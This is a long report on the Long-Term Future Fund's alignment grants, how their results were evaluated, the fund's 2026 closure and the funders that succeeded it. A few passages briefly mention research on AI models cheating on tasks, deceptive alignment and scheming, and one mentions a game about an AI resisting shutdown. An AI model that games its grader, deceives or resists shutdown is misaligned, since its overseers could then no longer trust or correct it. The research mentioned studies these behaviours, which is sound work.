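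Autoencoders became popular quickly. By spring 2024 the LTFF had raised its bar for interpretability applicants because the field had attracted so much money and hiring elsewhere, partly thanks to the LTFF's own grantees. Enthusiasm then cooled, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give autoencoders lower priority, after linear probes, which are simpler classifiers, did better at recognizing harmful requests. Researchers still use autoencoders to explore what a model represents, but few now expect them to explain a whole model on their own. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic used linear probes to examine how Claude Fable 5 represents tasks on which it could cheat.

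### Krueger's group and other new organizations

The LTFF also gave David Krueger $200,000 in start-up funds for computing at a new deep learning and alignment group at the University of Cambridge. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund lists the grant among the LTFF's earlier work and describes its purpose, but gives no outcome. Many projects share computing equipment, so it would be hard to tell which papers depended on it.

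The group's influence is easier to see in the people who passed through it. A university group can give newcomers supervision, which a stipend alone doesn't provide. In November 2022 the LTFF paid Alan Chan $12,321 for a four-month visit to work with Krueger on whether language models base their actions on later consequences. Gabriel Mukobi had gained research experience in the group before the LTFF helped pay for his master's degree. When Timaeus launched, its collaborators included a research assistant from Krueger's lab.

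Other LTFF grants went to organizations or future founders that later attracted much more money. Bergal and colleagues are the source for most of the early grants below, and the later amounts are SFF's recommendations.

| Organization | Early LTFF grant | Later SFF recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| MATS (trains alignment researchers) | $3,600 for a mentoring program with Hubinger, February 2022; $316,000, June 2022 | $289,000 (2025) |
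| PIBBSS (brings in other disciplines) | $180,200, June 2022 | $1,014,000 (2025) |
| Palisade Research (demonstrates dangerous AI abilities) | $98,000, July 2023 | $1,133,000 (2025) |
| Dovetail (agent foundations) | $8,000 to its founder, Alex Altair, February 2023 | $1,019,000 (2026) |

The later sums show that funders approved of the work, but they don't measure research results. Much of the money for PIBBSS and Palisade also came as matching pledges.

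### Grants without visible results

The LTFF's reports make failures hard to find. The fund paid out 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, but 52 recipients, who received $1.41 million, asked it not to report on them publicly. Bergal and colleagues explain only 15 of the roughly 275 remaining grants at any length. For most of the others, they list only a name, an amount and a short purpose.

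In March 2022, the LTFF gave $234,121 to trial a London organization that aimed to increase the number of AI safety researchers tenfold. In July it gave $100,000 for a video game about why an AI system might resist being switched off. The report came out more than a year after the first of these grants and gives no results for either project, though they may have done well later.

The managers admitted doubts about a few grants. One went to Solomon Sia to recommend changes to US rules on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The grant was $71,000 according to the write-up but $138,000 according to the table in the same report. Zhang thought it had been a reasonable bet but was still confused afterward about how happy to be with it.

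Some grantees' organizations closed. JJ Hepburn received $80,000 in February 2022 for health coaching for people in AI safety, and the charity he ran, AI Safety Support, later shut down. The coaching may still have helped people do better work, but that benefit wouldn't be visible in a list of publications.

Grants can also produce results that nobody expected. In February 2022 the LTFF gave $200,000 to the founders of Manifold Markets, a forecasting site that uses play money. Zhang mainly wanted to bring three strong engineers into this kind of work, and by June 2023 was less sure of the grant's value. The Manifold team later started a side project, Manifund, through which Timaeus got its first research money and Apollo got some of its early funding. Manifund may have mattered more for alignment than the forecasting site.

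Some very small grants had clear results. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent computers for a test of whether models that learn to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. In the published test, he and his coauthors found that models often don't follow instructions on the hard tasks, even when they could probably give the right answer.

### Theory or experiments?

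The clearest successes came from experiments. Apollo's tests appear in developers' safety reports, and sparse autoencoders spread to major AI companies within months. None of the theories that the LTFF and SFF supported has been used as widely. The LTFF described its 2022 grant to MATS as a way to get more alignment theorists, but the program's best-known participants include two experimenters, Hobbhahn and Cunningham.

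The comparison isn't quite fair to theory, though. Most of the independent alignment research that the LTFF funded was experimental, so most successes would be experiments even if theory were just as likely to succeed. Experiments also produce results within months, while Wentworth and Lorell needed years to get a usable theorem about natural latents.

After proving theorems about power-seeking, Alex Turner turned to steering vectors, in which researchers add a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations to push its answers in some direction. The LTFF gave his team $115,411 for this work in March 2023, and in April it approved another $220,000 for a year of his own research. Oliver Habryka still disagreed with much of Turner's approach but considered the grants to Turner among the fund's best in recent years. He thought the steering work was an obvious thing to try and wanted many more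 people to do it. He was also glad the theorems existed, but regretted their formal academic style, which had led people to read too much into them.

Turner's change of direction may be better evidence about him than about theory. Others moved the opposite way. Jeremy Gillen received a $40,000 LTFF stipend in October 2022 to work on problems with AI systems that plan using a model of the world, and now works on agent foundations at Resolution. Alfred Harwood received $11,000 from the LTFF in 2023 for mathematical work on decision-making. He later helped Gillen find the error in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 proof, a finding that was useful only to people who already cared about the theory.

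Some of the best experiments also began with conceptual work. Højmark and colleagues based their study on a distinction theorists had drawn years earlier between a model that shares its developers' goals and one that only performs well for the grader. They cite Hubinger's 2019 work on deceptive alignment, Joe Carlsmith's 2023 analysis of models that scheme, and Turner's argument that a model can earn reward without pursuing it. Without those ideas, they might not have known what to measure. Small funders can't take all the credit for the ideas either, since Open Philanthropy supported Carlsmith.

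## Has anyone measured what the grants achieved?

Several people have tried to evaluate the LTFF's grants or its way of choosing them, and Open Philanthropy has twice surveyed people in the field about what shaped their careers. These efforts give a rough idea of how often grantees produced something. What the money changed is much harder to judge, because none compared grantees with similar applicants the fund rejected.

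### The LTFF's grants from 2018 and 2019

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) checked what had become of the grants from November 2018 and April 2019, at least two years after they were made. He briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum for each one. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest, and rated the other 23.

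| Result | Grants | Share of grants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 |
| As expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 |
| Not as good as hoped | 3 | 13% | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, or 65% of the 17 grants that Sempere could judge. Those eleven received 41% of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30% to 40%, but didn't explain how he counted. He found this disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes.

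The six grants Sempere couldn't judge accounted for more money than any other group. He initially suspected that grantees with nothing online had produced nothing, but when he followed up on some of them, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere published only two of his ratings of individual grants. One was for a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about alignment. Sempere rated it better than expected because Miles's average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. He put the cost at 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after giving Miles's other supporters some of the credit, but he didn't know whether the videos had turned any viewers into researchers or donors. The other rating was for a $50,000 grant to a community center in Moscow, which he judged to have done as well as expected, relying heavily on the organizer's own account.

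Sempere kept the remaining ratings private because a mistaken public rating could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. That was considerate, but it means outsiders can't check his judgments or see how he rated any theorists, such as Alex Turner, whose first grant was in the April 2019 round.

Grantees who had already done similar work did much better than the rest. This supports the managers' habit of looking for a track record. But people with a track record may also be the most likely to do good work without a grant.

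Those two rounds included 28 grants, about 3% of the number the LTFF eventually made, and commenters told Sempere that the fund had already changed a lot by 2021. His percentages are therefore a poor guide to the later grants.

In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) also had six expert researchers estimate the relative value of nine grants, including the ones for AI Impacts and MIRI's retraining program. The researchers used two methods and gave 90% confidence ranges. For each of those two grants, two of five researchers contradicted themselves, because the ranges they gave with the two methods didn't overlap. Sempere thought procedures like these might be useful for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements. For important decisions, he recommended modeling in detail how a grant leads to its effects.

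### Giving What We Can's evaluation

Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluated the LTFF in 2023 to decide whether to recommend it. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* says the fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them and plenty of use for more money. The evaluators knew of no clearly better option for donors who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risks. They gave the LTFF their top rating and half the budget of their own Risks and Resilience Fund. They also thought the LTFF should reply to applicants faster and keep better records of its reasoning.

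None of these findings is about what earlier grantees had produced. Giving What We Can spent an average of about 10 researcher-days on each organization it examined that year, and only part of that time went into the evaluation itself. Its researchers also had conflicts of interest, limited access to information and little expertise in the field.

The top rating was also relative to alternatives in the same field. When Giving What We Can evaluated GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, it could check detailed estimates of how much good each dollar did. Nobody has comparable estimates for alignment research, so a donor who saw both recommendations could easily have overestimated the evidence for the LTFF.

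The recommendation ended when the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026. Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds* explains that the 2023 conclusion doesn't apply to the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, because it has new full-time managers and a slightly different remit. This makes sense, because Giving What We Can had endorsed a particular team's way of choosing grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's departing head wrote in its closing announcement that the track record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people.

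Replacing the recommendation has been slow. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the organisation approached eight possible funds and evaluators in 2026, but only one, a fund for nuclear weapons policy, was ready. The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation, probably in early 2027, when there should be some grants to examine.

### What people in the field say influenced them

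In 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people already in the field about what had brought them there. It invited most of them because its staff or advisers expected them to have especially valuable careers. When respondents named the few largest influences on them, roughly 40% of the credit went to organizations, 30% to conversations and other contact with specific people, 15% to books and other writing, and 10% to local groups and discussion sites.

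Before the survey, Open Philanthropy's staff thought a few projects might have had over 100 times as much impact on respondents as the rest, but respondents spread the credit much more evenly. This is some evidence against the idea that a handful of projects did nearly all the good. The survey measured influence on careers, though, and a few of those careers may still produce most of the useful research.

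The staff acknowledged that they had mainly collected success stories. The survey mostly missed people who started moving into this work and then gave up. A funder that wants to know whether a stipend helped someone stay in the field needs responses from those people too.

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal, the LTFF's former chair, published some results of a second survey, from 2023. Respondents listed, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. University groups came first, named by 82 of 329 people, followed by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours with 66. Fourteen named Open Philanthropy, seven named the FTX Future Fund and six named MATS.

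The LTFF and SFF don't appear in the published results, even though these include items that only five people named, so probably few respondents thought of either fund as a main influence. The grants could still have mattered, because someone who joined the field through a program that the LTFF helped pay for would probably name the program, and a stipend usually comes after a person has become interested in the subject.

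Sixty percent of respondents named at least one program or organization that Bergal's team was funding. She warned that the team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organizations that recruit and train people, and that a survey from Open Philanthropy may have reminded respondents of projects the organization funded. Her team was also evaluating its own grants.

Bergal separately asked several people about their careers, choosing some of them because their stories supported her case. Marius Hobbhahn told her that his personal grants had been "super important". He said they eased his worries about money and a stable career, and that he was encouraged that someone was willing to bet on him. This is better evidence than a list of his later achievements, because he describes what the money changed. But he also said that Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS, and he credited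 people who had encouraged him and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital.

### How much is a new researcher worth?

Even if evaluators knew how many researchers a fund had added to the field, they would still have to decide how much that was worth. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports how a blogger's readers with alignment experience answered this question. The blogger excluded 11 of the 61 respondents, mostly for failing a comprehension question.

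Respondents compared the value of various goods with that of one extra typical technical alignment researcher graduating from a program like MATS. At the median, they valued $1 million for a good grantmaker to distribute as highly as eight such researchers. That works out to $125,000 per researcher, which is the value of adding the researcher, not a year's salary. The other values below come from ratios that readers calculated from the results.

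| Good | Value in new technical researchers |
|---|---|
| A typical AI policy worker | 0.7 |
| A typical AI journalist | 1.2 |
| A good maker of explanatory videos | 2 |
| An academic working on technical AI | 5 |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 |
| An extraordinary AI policy worker | 15 |
| A 5-point improvement in US AI policy | 65 |

By this standard, an average LTFF grant of $43,000 would be worth making if it had about a one-in-three chance of adding a technical researcher the field would not otherwise have had. But individual answers varied widely, and the blogger recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point.

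Critics complained about the questions. The policy improvement meant moving the likely outcome from the 50th to the 55th percentile of possible US policies, as ranked by each respondent. One critic found it absurd to value this at only about $8 million, given the US government's power over AI companies, though they admitted to being biased. Others thought the definition was so loose that any clarification could change the answer wildly. One reader couldn't tell whether the academic would work for a year or a whole career.

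Another commenter noted that adding one person to a MATS group cost only a quarter or a fifth of what respondents thought a researcher was worth, taking that value as $100,000. Someone else objected that other people had usually paid for much of a participant's earlier training, and that the last person a program admits is probably weaker than its typical graduate. The same objections apply to stipends. The LTFF often paid people who had already spent months learning about alignment, so it can't take credit for their whole value.

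### Why results are hard to attribute

Large successes are so rare that luck can hide how good a funder's judgment is. If every grant has a 2% chance of leading to an important organization, a fund that makes 100 grants has a 13% chance of producing none and a 14% chance of producing four or more. Two funds with equally good judgment could easily end up with very different records.

Several funders often support the same person or organization, and each can claim the whole result. If a new organization needed money from four funders and would have failed had any one of them declined, each can correctly say that its grant made the difference, so adding up their claims counts one organization four times. The total can also be too low. If either of two funders would have paid for everything alone, neither grant made a difference, even though the organization needed one of them.

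The Shapley value, an idea from game theory that Sempere used for Miles's videos, avoids this double counting. It is the average of what a funder adds when it joins, taken over every possible order in which the funders could join. Each of the four essential funders gets a quarter of the credit, and each of the two interchangeable ones gets half. This divides credit fairly for something that has already happened, but someone still has to estimate what would have happened with each combination of funders, and that information is usually missing.

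The public record is incomplete because some recipients asked the LTFF not to report on their grants. They received about 12% of the money in the period that Bergal and colleagues cover. Their work may have been unusually sensitive, or some of them may have worried about failing in public. In either case, the grants that were reported aren't a random sample.

An evaluation's results also depend on its timing. A review two years after the LTFF's 2021 grant to Wentworth would have missed *Natural Latents*. An early review can also be too generous, as a review of sparse autoencoders might have been in early 2024, before enthusiasm for them cooled.

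Finally, evaluators get little reward for this work. Larks, a commenter on Eevee's (2023) EA Forum post *Why isn't there a charity evaluator for longtermist projects?*, described doing something similar for many years. Larks said that it had become a huge amount of "somewhat painful work", that it was never clear how many people it helped, and that much less careful posts got just as much approval from readers.

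A funder could afford to review its grants, though. At 10 hours per grant, reviewing all 820 or so of the LTFF's grants would take about four years of full-time work. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $820,000, or a little over 2% of what the fund gave away.

### A worked estimate

Suppose a fund makes 100 grants of $43,000, for a total of $4.3 million. Suppose also that two recipients start organizations and, for simplicity, that the other 98 grants achieve nothing. The value of the fund's work then depends on what the two founders would have done without their grants.

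| What would have happened without the grants | Organization-years gained | Cost per organization-year |
|---|---|---|
| Both start their organizations at the same time anyway | 0 | No gain |
| One starts at the same time and the other a year later | 1 | $4.3 million |
| Both start a year later | 2 | $2.15 million |
| One starts at the same time; the other never starts an organization that would have lasted five years | 5 | $860,000 |

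The fund would list the same two grantees and two new organizations as successes in all four cases. Success stories, even if they are all true, therefore aren't enough to determine what the grants achieved.

Someone also has to pay to run the organizations during the extra years. Apollo's first team, for example, cost about $2 million to run for a year. If both founders in the example start a year early, the $4.3 million in grants adds two organization-years, and the same money could have paid for about two more years of an existing group of that size. The grants look much better if one founder would never have started, or if some of the other 98 recipients did useful research.

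The estimate also leaves out what the founders gave up. They might have done valuable research that year, or joined an organization that badly needed them. Someone else might have started a similar group if they hadn't.

A calculation in 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* depends on the same kind of guess. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of those people around 10% more likely to join, equivalent to nearly 100 careers. If the true figure were 1%, the total would be about 10. BlueDot can't work out the percentage without knowing what those people would have done otherwise.

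### Following the applicants who were turned down

The most useful comparison would be between applicants who just passed the LTFF's funding threshold and those who just missed it. When the threshold was 2.5, for example, an applicant with an average score of 2.6 got a grant and one with 2.4 didn't, though they were probably similar in most other ways. If many more of the funded applicants than the unfunded ones were working on alignment three years later, the grants would be the likely reason.

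The LTFF's scores suit this purpose fairly well, because managers scored applications more carefully when they were close to the threshold. An evaluator would need those scores, the dates of the decisions, and each applicant's later jobs, publications and funding. They would also need to compare people who applied at about the same time, because applicants who just missed the threshold after FTX collapsed, for example, also had fewer other sources of funding.

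Some rejected applicants would have found another funder. This wouldn't invalidate a comparison between them and the LTFF's grantees, because the fund's counterfactual impact depends on whether its grantees could also have found other funding. Rejected people can also do very well. Ryan Kidd, who now co-leads MATS, told Bergal that he had applied unsuccessfully to two research organizations before joining the MATS pilot.

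The LTFF has rejected enough applicants for a useful study. Judging by its acceptance rates, it rejected roughly 330 applications after full consideration between January 2022 and April 2023, and about 510 more between May 2023 and March 2024.

Even so, a study could answer only some questions. If 50% of funded applicants stayed in the field, compared with 30% of those just below the threshold, an evaluator would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. If the rates were 50% and 40%, each group would need about 380 people, probably more than had scores close to the threshold. If grants doubled the chance of founding an organization from 1% to 2%, each group would need more than 2,300 people, which exceeds the number of grants the LTFF made in its whole existence.

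The comparison would also apply only to borderline applicants, so it wouldn't show what difference the LTFF made by funding someone like Wentworth, whose application was far above the threshold. For such applicants, an evaluator would have to ask what other offers they had at the time and whether they would have accepted them.

The LTFF collected some of the information for such a study. Grantees sent progress reports every six months, and managers looked closely at earlier grants when grantees reapplied. But people who had left the field were unlikely to reapply, and the reports didn't cover applicants who never got a grant. In 2024 one of the managers agreed that the fund should publish more evaluations of its past grants. It had commissioned some work like this, but the managers were unhappy with the results.

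## Why did the Long-Term Future Fund close, and who makes such grants now?

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced in the summer of 2026, no later than August 10, that they were closing the fund. It still had money and pending applications. Caleb Parikh, its last head, gave the reasons in the closing announcement and warned that the other managers might disagree with some of them.

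### Why the managers stepped back

The LTFF closed partly because other funders had arrived. Few similar funders existed in 2017, but by 2026 other grantmakers were running large programs for technical AI safety, career changes, policy and fieldbuilding, and the LTFF's managers regularly advised new funds. None of the programs on Parikh's list is specifically for theory, however, so the arrival of these funders is a weaker reason to leave theory to others than to leave them some other kinds of grant.

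Parikh also thought the managers' time was better spent on other work. The LTFF had always relied on people who spent most of their time on the kind of work it funded, because Parikh doubts that full-time grantmakers develop deep enough views of the field. But small grants come in large numbers, and handling them well takes people who can concentrate on it. The part-time managers didn't have enough time, which had already caused the slow replies and one-person reviews that Bergal described in 2023. Several of them now had projects that seemed more valuable than evaluating applications. Oliver Habryka, for example, was starting a funding platform called Lightcone Commons.

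The third reason was legal and reputational. Most LTFF grants caused no difficulty for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. But many of the grants Parikh was most excited about were legally complex because they went to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to policy advocacy. Others could have hurt the reputation of the charity or of effective altruism. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and Parikh increasingly considered only grants the charity could comfortably handle. Parikh thought this tradeoff was reasonable for the charity but didn't want to keep making it.

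Independent theorists are individuals, so a grant to one could be complex even if the research was harmless. The managers had found this with John Wentworth's open-ended proposal in 2021.

Parikh doesn't say how many grants the fund dropped for legal reasons, or how much staff time they took. The fund probably closed mainly because its managers wanted to do other work. The same charity immediately opened another fund that makes small grants to individuals, which it would have had little reason to do if it thought such grants were no longer needed or not worth the risk.

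### The remaining money and the name

The LTFF's managers believed that donors had trusted them personally, so they decided to distribute up to three-quarters of the balance themselves, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons. The rest was to go to the new Transformative AI Fund as a starting grant. Lowe Lundin, who runs that fund, could make recommendations about the larger share, but the LTFF's managers made the final decisions.

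The published amounts don't quite match this split. The LTFF contributed about $2 million to Lightcone Commons, and the new fund's starting grant was about $1 million, which is closer to two-thirds and one-third. The figures may be loosely rounded, or the starting grant may include money from elsewhere.

Habryka had a conflict of interest because he was an LTFF manager and also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, which owns the platform. Lightcone waived its usual 5% fee, about $100,000 on $2 million. It still gained another funder for its first round and nearly all the recent LTFF applications that applicants agreed to share.

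The managers chose not to hand over the LTFF's name. Parikh thought that a new team using it would start with a reputation it hadn't earned, good or bad, and that a new name would push donors to judge Lundin on Lundin's own record. The Transformative AI Fund also has a narrower scope than the LTFF, which could support anything that might improve the long-run future. The new fund covers biosecurity and nuclear risk only where they involve AI.

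### A full-time team for small grants

The Transformative AI Fund has hired full-time staff, as some of the LTFF's critics wanted. Lundin previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and worked on AI in venture capital. At launch, EA Funds was hiring a program officer to work alongside Lundin, and Parikh stayed on as an adviser. Lundin's experience is mainly in choosing grants and building organizations, so the fund will probably need outside advice on theory.

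EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* says grants are usually $10,000 to $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000. Anyone can apply at any time, including individuals. The fund's $1 million starting grant would pay for about 23 grants of the LTFF's average size. The LTFF made 159 grants in the 11 months to March 2024, so the new fund has to raise much more money before it can replace the LTFF.

Lundin's team wants to answer quickly, because an applicant who waits too long may take a safe job or start a doctorate instead. But it declined to promise a response time until it knew what it could manage, and warned that the first few months would be slow. The LTFF, by contrast, used to promise an answer within eight weeks. The new fund also plans quarterly reports with response times, totals by subject and explanations of representative grants. It promised the first by the end of 2026. The totals will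 include sensitive grants without naming them, which would fix one of the gaps in the LTFF's public record.

The fund mainly aims to help people start things. That suits a theorist who needs a first grant for a new idea, but it is a weaker fit for one in the fourth year of the same research, who is neither new nor about to found an organization. EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to make up for the rest, so it should at least accept the risk that a theory fails.

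### Lightcone Commons

Habryka built Lightcone Commons because he had come to think SFF was too cautious and imposed too many rules. It uses the S-Process, which he had helped develop for SFF. He told Chen that the final push came in 2026, when SFF stopped speculation grants to advocacy organizations. He said about 25 organizations had expected money from these grants, and the delay affected between $3 million and $10 million. These figures are guesses, and he had taken a side in the dispute.

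Lightcone Commons expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million in its first round. Jaan Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them. Funders can see all the applications and most of the evaluations before committing money, and can see how the grants would change if they gave more or less.

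Evaluators prioritize projects much as SFF's recommenders do. Funders can also rank projects, or rank the evaluators they trust. When two people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one evaluator directs $1 million and wants to give a theorist $150,000, while another directs $500,000 and would give at most $100,000. They pay about $67,000 and $33,000 of the first $100,000, and the evaluator with the larger budget pays the remaining $50,000. Nobody can veto the grant, so a theorist still needs only one strong supporter, as at SFF.

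Several of Habryka's changes help people who work alone:

- Applicants no longer need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms in the main round.
- They don't have to find a fiscal sponsor. Lightcone Commons' *Apply* says the platform will provide sponsorship if an individual's work counts as charitable, and some of its funders can pay for work that doesn't.
- The software gives no special treatment to matching pledges, which suit lone theorists badly.
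- The application has only four required sections, and applicants can keep editing it after they submit it.

Residents of some countries are still at a disadvantage. Habryka said that, in his experience, sending grants to India or Russia was nearly impossible. An independent researcher in India suggested that Lightcone could buy research under an ordinary contract instead, because Indian law treats payment for services differently from a foreign donation. Habryka thought this might work and said he would look into it.

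Evaluators can also ignore applications outside their own subjects, which SFF's recommenders can't do. Mowshowitz, one of the first evaluators, planned to skip most applications outside his main interests. This should give specialists more time for what they understand. But according to Habryka, SFF had at least one person investigate every application, and the Commons doesn't guarantee that. An unknown theorist could get little more than a first look from Lightcone's staff, who rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it. One commenter asked whether these ratings would end up influencing who gets funded. They easily could, even unintentionally, if busy evaluators start with the highest-rated applications.

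### Who the evaluators are, and what they earn

Evaluators receive 2% of the money funders direct through them, and Lightcone takes another 3%. An evaluator who directs $2 million would earn $40,000 for work that Lightcone estimates will take at least 60 to 80 hours in the first round. SFF had trouble getting enough time from its recommenders, so paying evaluators this well may help.

The fee could also hurt small applicants, because evaluators could earn more per hour by concentrating on large grants. Recommending $40,000 for a theorist earns an evaluator $800, while recommending $1 million for an organization earns $20,000, and the organization probably doesn't take 25 times as long to check. Funders can see how evaluators reason and could move their money away from anyone who neglected small applications, but they would have to notice the good ones that the evaluator had skipped.

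The first evaluators included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, Parikh, Habryka, and Yafah Edelman of the research group Epoch AI. Yudkowsky and Soares worked on agent foundations for years and can judge it better than most grantmakers. It is less clear whether they would fund more of it, since MIRI has moved away from theory.

A commenter also questioned the platform's speed, pointing out that rounds every three months, with a deadline two months before each decision, would leave applicants waiting two to five months. Habryka replied that only the first round needed such an early deadline. He expected later waits to average about two months, and hoped to hold monthly rounds from early 2027, with decisions in two or three weeks. Some funders also give people they choose a budget for immediate grants, and Lightcone wants most successful applicants to get part of their money this way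 within one or two weeks. The LTFF's median reply took 29 days in the period Bergal and colleagues describe. The Commons would be much slower than that on its original schedule, but faster if all these plans work.

Lightcone Commons had decided its first grants by mid-November 2026. Its funders and evaluators choose whether to publish their individual decisions, so grants to theorists may be harder to count there than at SFF, which publishes every recommendation.

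### What Lightspeed Grants cost

Lightcone Infrastructure had tried something similar in 2023. Its *Launching Lightspeed Grants* describes a program with about five evaluators, Tallinn as the main funder, and an application that should take one or two hours. Applicants who tended to procrastinate could join weekly online sessions to fill out the form together.

The round distributed just under $10 million. Lightcone paid five evaluators $20,000 each, and its staff spent roughly eight months of working time on the round, much of it Habryka's. He estimated afterward that Lightcone would need about $500,000 a year to run such rounds again. Lightcone didn't hold a second round because Open Philanthropy had refused to pay for this work and Lightcone was dealing with a lawsuit from FTX.

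That $500,000 is about 5% of what Lightspeed gave away, and the Commons also charges 5%. On a $20 million round, its fees would bring in $600,000 for Lightcone and $400,000 for evaluators. The Commons therefore has a way to pay for itself that Lightspeed lacked, as long as funders keep using it.

### Other places to apply

Some LTFF managers continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which Parikh also runs. The fund put about $2 million into the first Commons round. It focuses almost entirely on AI, though Habryka says it will also pay for less direct work, such as building communities of people concerned about AI.

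Manifund uses regranting, giving chosen people budgets to spend on their own judgment. Evan Hubinger and Tristan Hume decided to support Apollo Research this way. Manifund also handles payments for a separate $1 million round with grants of $5,000 to $50,000. According to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai*, individuals can apply without a legal entity. The round accepts exploratory work from people whose earlier achievements justify it. One reviewer, Gavin Leech of Arb Research, was looking for critiques and "weird maybe-cool ideas", so conceptual work has a chance.

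The blogger Scott Alexander runs ACX Grants, which funds projects ranging from asteroid detection to famine relief. His *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications (6.4%). Alexander said he turned down many good ideas, sometimes because he and his evaluators couldn't study them closely enough to be comfortable funding them, which is a particular problem for theory. The AI projects he chose included $15,000 for training language models to report honestly on how they make decisions, and $5,000 for about five thousand AI-written novels in which AI turns out well, a half-serious attempt to give future models better examples to learn from. The program does fund strange ideas, but both of these projects produce something an evaluator can look at within months.

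Governments now fund alignment research too. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, leads the Alignment Project, which has £27 million from public and private partners, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. It chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications, an acceptance rate of about 7%. The applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, which suggests that most applicants already had an employer.

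The table compares the funders most relevant to someone who works alone, with the LTFF for reference.

| Funder | Who decides | Usual grant | Timing | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF (closed) | Part-time managers | About $43,000 on average | Always open | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Full-time staff | $10,000 to $150,000 | Always open | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | Funders, with advice from paid evaluators | No set range | About every three months, plus some immediate grants | Yes, with sponsorship if the work is charitable |
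| SFF | Recommenders, for Tallinn and (in 2026) Moskovitz | About $390,000 on average in 2025 | Yearly, plus speculation grants | Nearly always through a sponsor |
| grantmaking.ai | Named reviewers | $5,000 to $50,000 | One $1 million round | Yes |
| ACX Grants | Alexander, with evaluators | Mostly $5,000 to $100,000 | One round in 2025 | Yes |

An individual now has more places to apply than in 2021, but some of the funders in the table share judges. Parikh runs the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, advises the Transformative AI Fund and evaluates for the Commons. Mowshowitz and Soares have both advised SFF and the Commons. Tallinn and Moskovitz are the largest named donors to the Commons, and they also funded SFF's 2026 main round, according to SFF's grant list. Funders also share applications with each other. This saves applicants a lot of work, but an application that made a poor impression on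 one funder may also reach the next.

None of these funders has a program for alignment theory. The LTFF didn't either, but over nine years its managers got to know many of the people working on it. Those managers now control only part of the money, and the new full-time staff will have to learn who the theorists are.

### Is the field short of organizations or of judgment?

Many of these plans depend on money that has not arrived yet. Employees of AI companies hold shares they will be able to sell when Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and some want to give away much of the proceeds. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what people intend to give to all causes. Five percent of the lower figure would be $1.85 billion a year for AI safety. By comparison, Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field, was on track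 to spend more than $1 billion on AI safety in 2026.

EA Funds argues that the field doesn't have enough organizations to use so much money. Fellowships and courses train many people, but few programs help anyone start an organization for them to work in. New organizations take time to grow, so somebody has to make the first small grants before the big donors arrive. Austin Chen of Manifund also thinks that when money is plentiful, organizations, people and good ideas are scarce. He often meets students who have read Ransohoff's essay and want to help distribute the money, and he thinks they should start projects that could use it.

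Parikh thinks that to spend billions of dollars well, the field needs to get better at noticing important considerations that others underrate, and then acting on them. Parikh considers this more urgent than hiring more evaluators, though that would get more applications read. Habryka doubts that grantmaking should be a specialized profession at all, because people who do nothing else lose touch with the work they fund. Mowshowitz predicts that new donors, left to themselves, will mostly choose safe and easily understood projects, give their money to cautious institutions, or wait for years without giving much. He also expects them to miss small and unusual opportunities.

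Each of them had a stake in their own view. EA Funds was raising money for a fund that helps new organizations start, Habryka was recruiting donors for a platform that sells access to good evaluators, and Parikh was explaining a decision to stop full-time grantmaking. The two views are compatible, since a field can be short of both organizations and people who can judge which ones to fund.

In 2026, though, the small funders were still short of money. EA Funds thought it could spend several times its starting grant, and Mowshowitz wanted SFF's applicants to get far more than the round could give them. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution supports EA Funds' argument, because it gave one new organization with experienced founders more money at once than the LTFF distributed in nine years.

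A theorist who wants to keep working alone does little to solve a shortage of organizations, and can use only one salary and perhaps some travel money, however much is available. Someone willing to lead a group is in a much better position to get funding. Alex Altair went from a small LTFF grant to more than $1 million for his group, Dovetail. But running a group takes time away from research, and a good theorist isn't necessarily good at managing people.

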